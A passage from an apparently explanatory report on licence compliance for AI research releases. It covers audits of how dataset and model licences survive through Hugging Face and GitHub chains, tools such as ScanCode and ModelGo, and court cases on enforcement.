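Jewitt and colleagues also found that models kept the copyright notices of fully documented datasets in 16 of 58 cases (27.59%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 40%, even if they were a random sample. In the larger sample of links between a model and an application, only 121 of 2,104 (5.75%) preserved the model's notice.

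These figures do not measure how often people broke a licence. MIT requires a notice in copies of the licensed material, but a model trained on a dataset may contain no copy of it. Similarly, an application that tells the user's computer to download a model might not itself distribute the model. An owner who forgets to include the licence text has not broken a licence, and a court could well treat the licence label as permission on the standard terms. Jewitt and colleagues explicitly leave open whether a dataset's licence binds a particular model.

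The sample is also unusual, because only 7.1% of Hugging Face models list their training data. The audit looked for licences only in files with likely names. The researchers tested this method against full scans of 1,089 repositories and found that it missed the licences completely in 6.4% of them. That error is too small to explain a failure rate above 95%.

The missing text still causes practical problems. Anyone who redistributes an MIT-labelled dataset has to include its copyright notice, which they can't do if the publisher never wrote one.

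#### Labels that change along the way

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (July 2026), from the same Canadian research group, traced 232,270 chains to see whether licence terms survived. They found that 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. For example, a popular model for comparing sentences has an Apache 2.0 label, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three have share-alike terms.

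Where the dataset, model and application all had a recognisable licence, 37.5% of chains lost at least one type of licence along the way. Permissive licences lasted from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, compared with 4.7% for share-alike licences. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence that restricts how people use it, but 314 of the 321 applications built on it with a known licence did not keep that type of licence.

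This study tracked licence labels, not the text of the licences. A change of label can be lawful, because a programmer who only calls StarCoder can choose a different licence for their own code. The results are therefore stronger evidence of lost licence information than of infringement. That loss is still discouraging for partners who want to restrict the use of a model organism, since many later users may never see the restriction.

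### Tools for finding conflicts

Software companies use programs such as FOSSology and Black Duck to find licences and flag incompatible ones. ModelGo does something similar for AI projects by comparing the declared licences of their components. But Jewitt and colleagues report that no tool follows a licence from a Hugging Face dataset to a GitHub application.

SPDX and CycloneDX are two standard formats for a bill of materials, a machine-readable record of an AI project's components and licences. The partners could save their list in either format, but they would still have to fill in most of it by hand.

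In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict missing details, including licences, from a model's configuration file and tags. Filling these gaps raised the number of licence histories they could trace from 60,965 to 131,356. The share of licence patterns with a conflict rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%, and the most common conflict was a non-commercial licence followed by one that allows commercial use.

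Predicting a model's licence with a classifier is useful for deciding which models to investigate, but the prediction doesn't give anyone permission to use the model. If the classifier predicts Apache 2.0 but the owner never granted that licence, the user still has no licence.

For a project with ten artifacts, a careful person with a spreadsheet is probably enough. ScanCode, which can recognise more than 32,000 licence texts and variants, is also worth running on each repository before publication. It should find a forgotten GPL notice, but it may miss a function that somebody pasted without its notice.

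### Whether anyone enforces the terms

Researchers can reasonably object that nobody will sue a university over a missing notice file. The licence compliance rulings that the two audits cite all concern ordinary software, not SAEs, model organisms or other AI safety releases. In 2024, for example, a Paris appeal court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay substantial damages for breaking the GPL. In 2023, a Milan court held that a company that broke a BSD licence lost its permission retroactively, so its commercial distribution was infringement.

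A model developer has less reason to sue a university. The developer often benefits from the research, would have trouble proving a financial loss and might have to defend its claim to copyright in the weights. It could also just ask the university to add the notice.

Takedowns are a more realistic risk, particularly for data. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label without the rights holders' agreement. In 2023, a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal. The dispute was about copying the books, not breaching the MIT licence, but it shows that a permissive label does not protect users if whoever applied it had no right to do so.

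Owners sometimes relicense models voluntarily. Arcee AI announced in *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* that it was moving a whole family of models to that licence. A sole owner can do this easily, but partners in a joint project may need to find everyone who contributed. That could take months if one of the partners has closed or a former student owns part of the code.

Making a release usable by other researchers is a much better reason to document it carefully than the risk of a lawsuit, which is a weak one. A cautious company may refuse to test a sparse autoencoder that has no clear licence, and a university may decline to build on a dataset of uncertain origin. Adding the correct files takes the partners perhaps a day if they do it while the people who know these details still work on the project.

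If the partners find a mistake after publication, they should correct the files, explain the change and keep a dated record of the old version. A missing notice is easy to restore. If the licence was too permissive, they can change it for future downloads, but people who already have copies can probably keep relying on the old licence for anything the partners had the right to license. The old licence never gave those people permission to use material that belonged to somebody else, so the partners should warn them.
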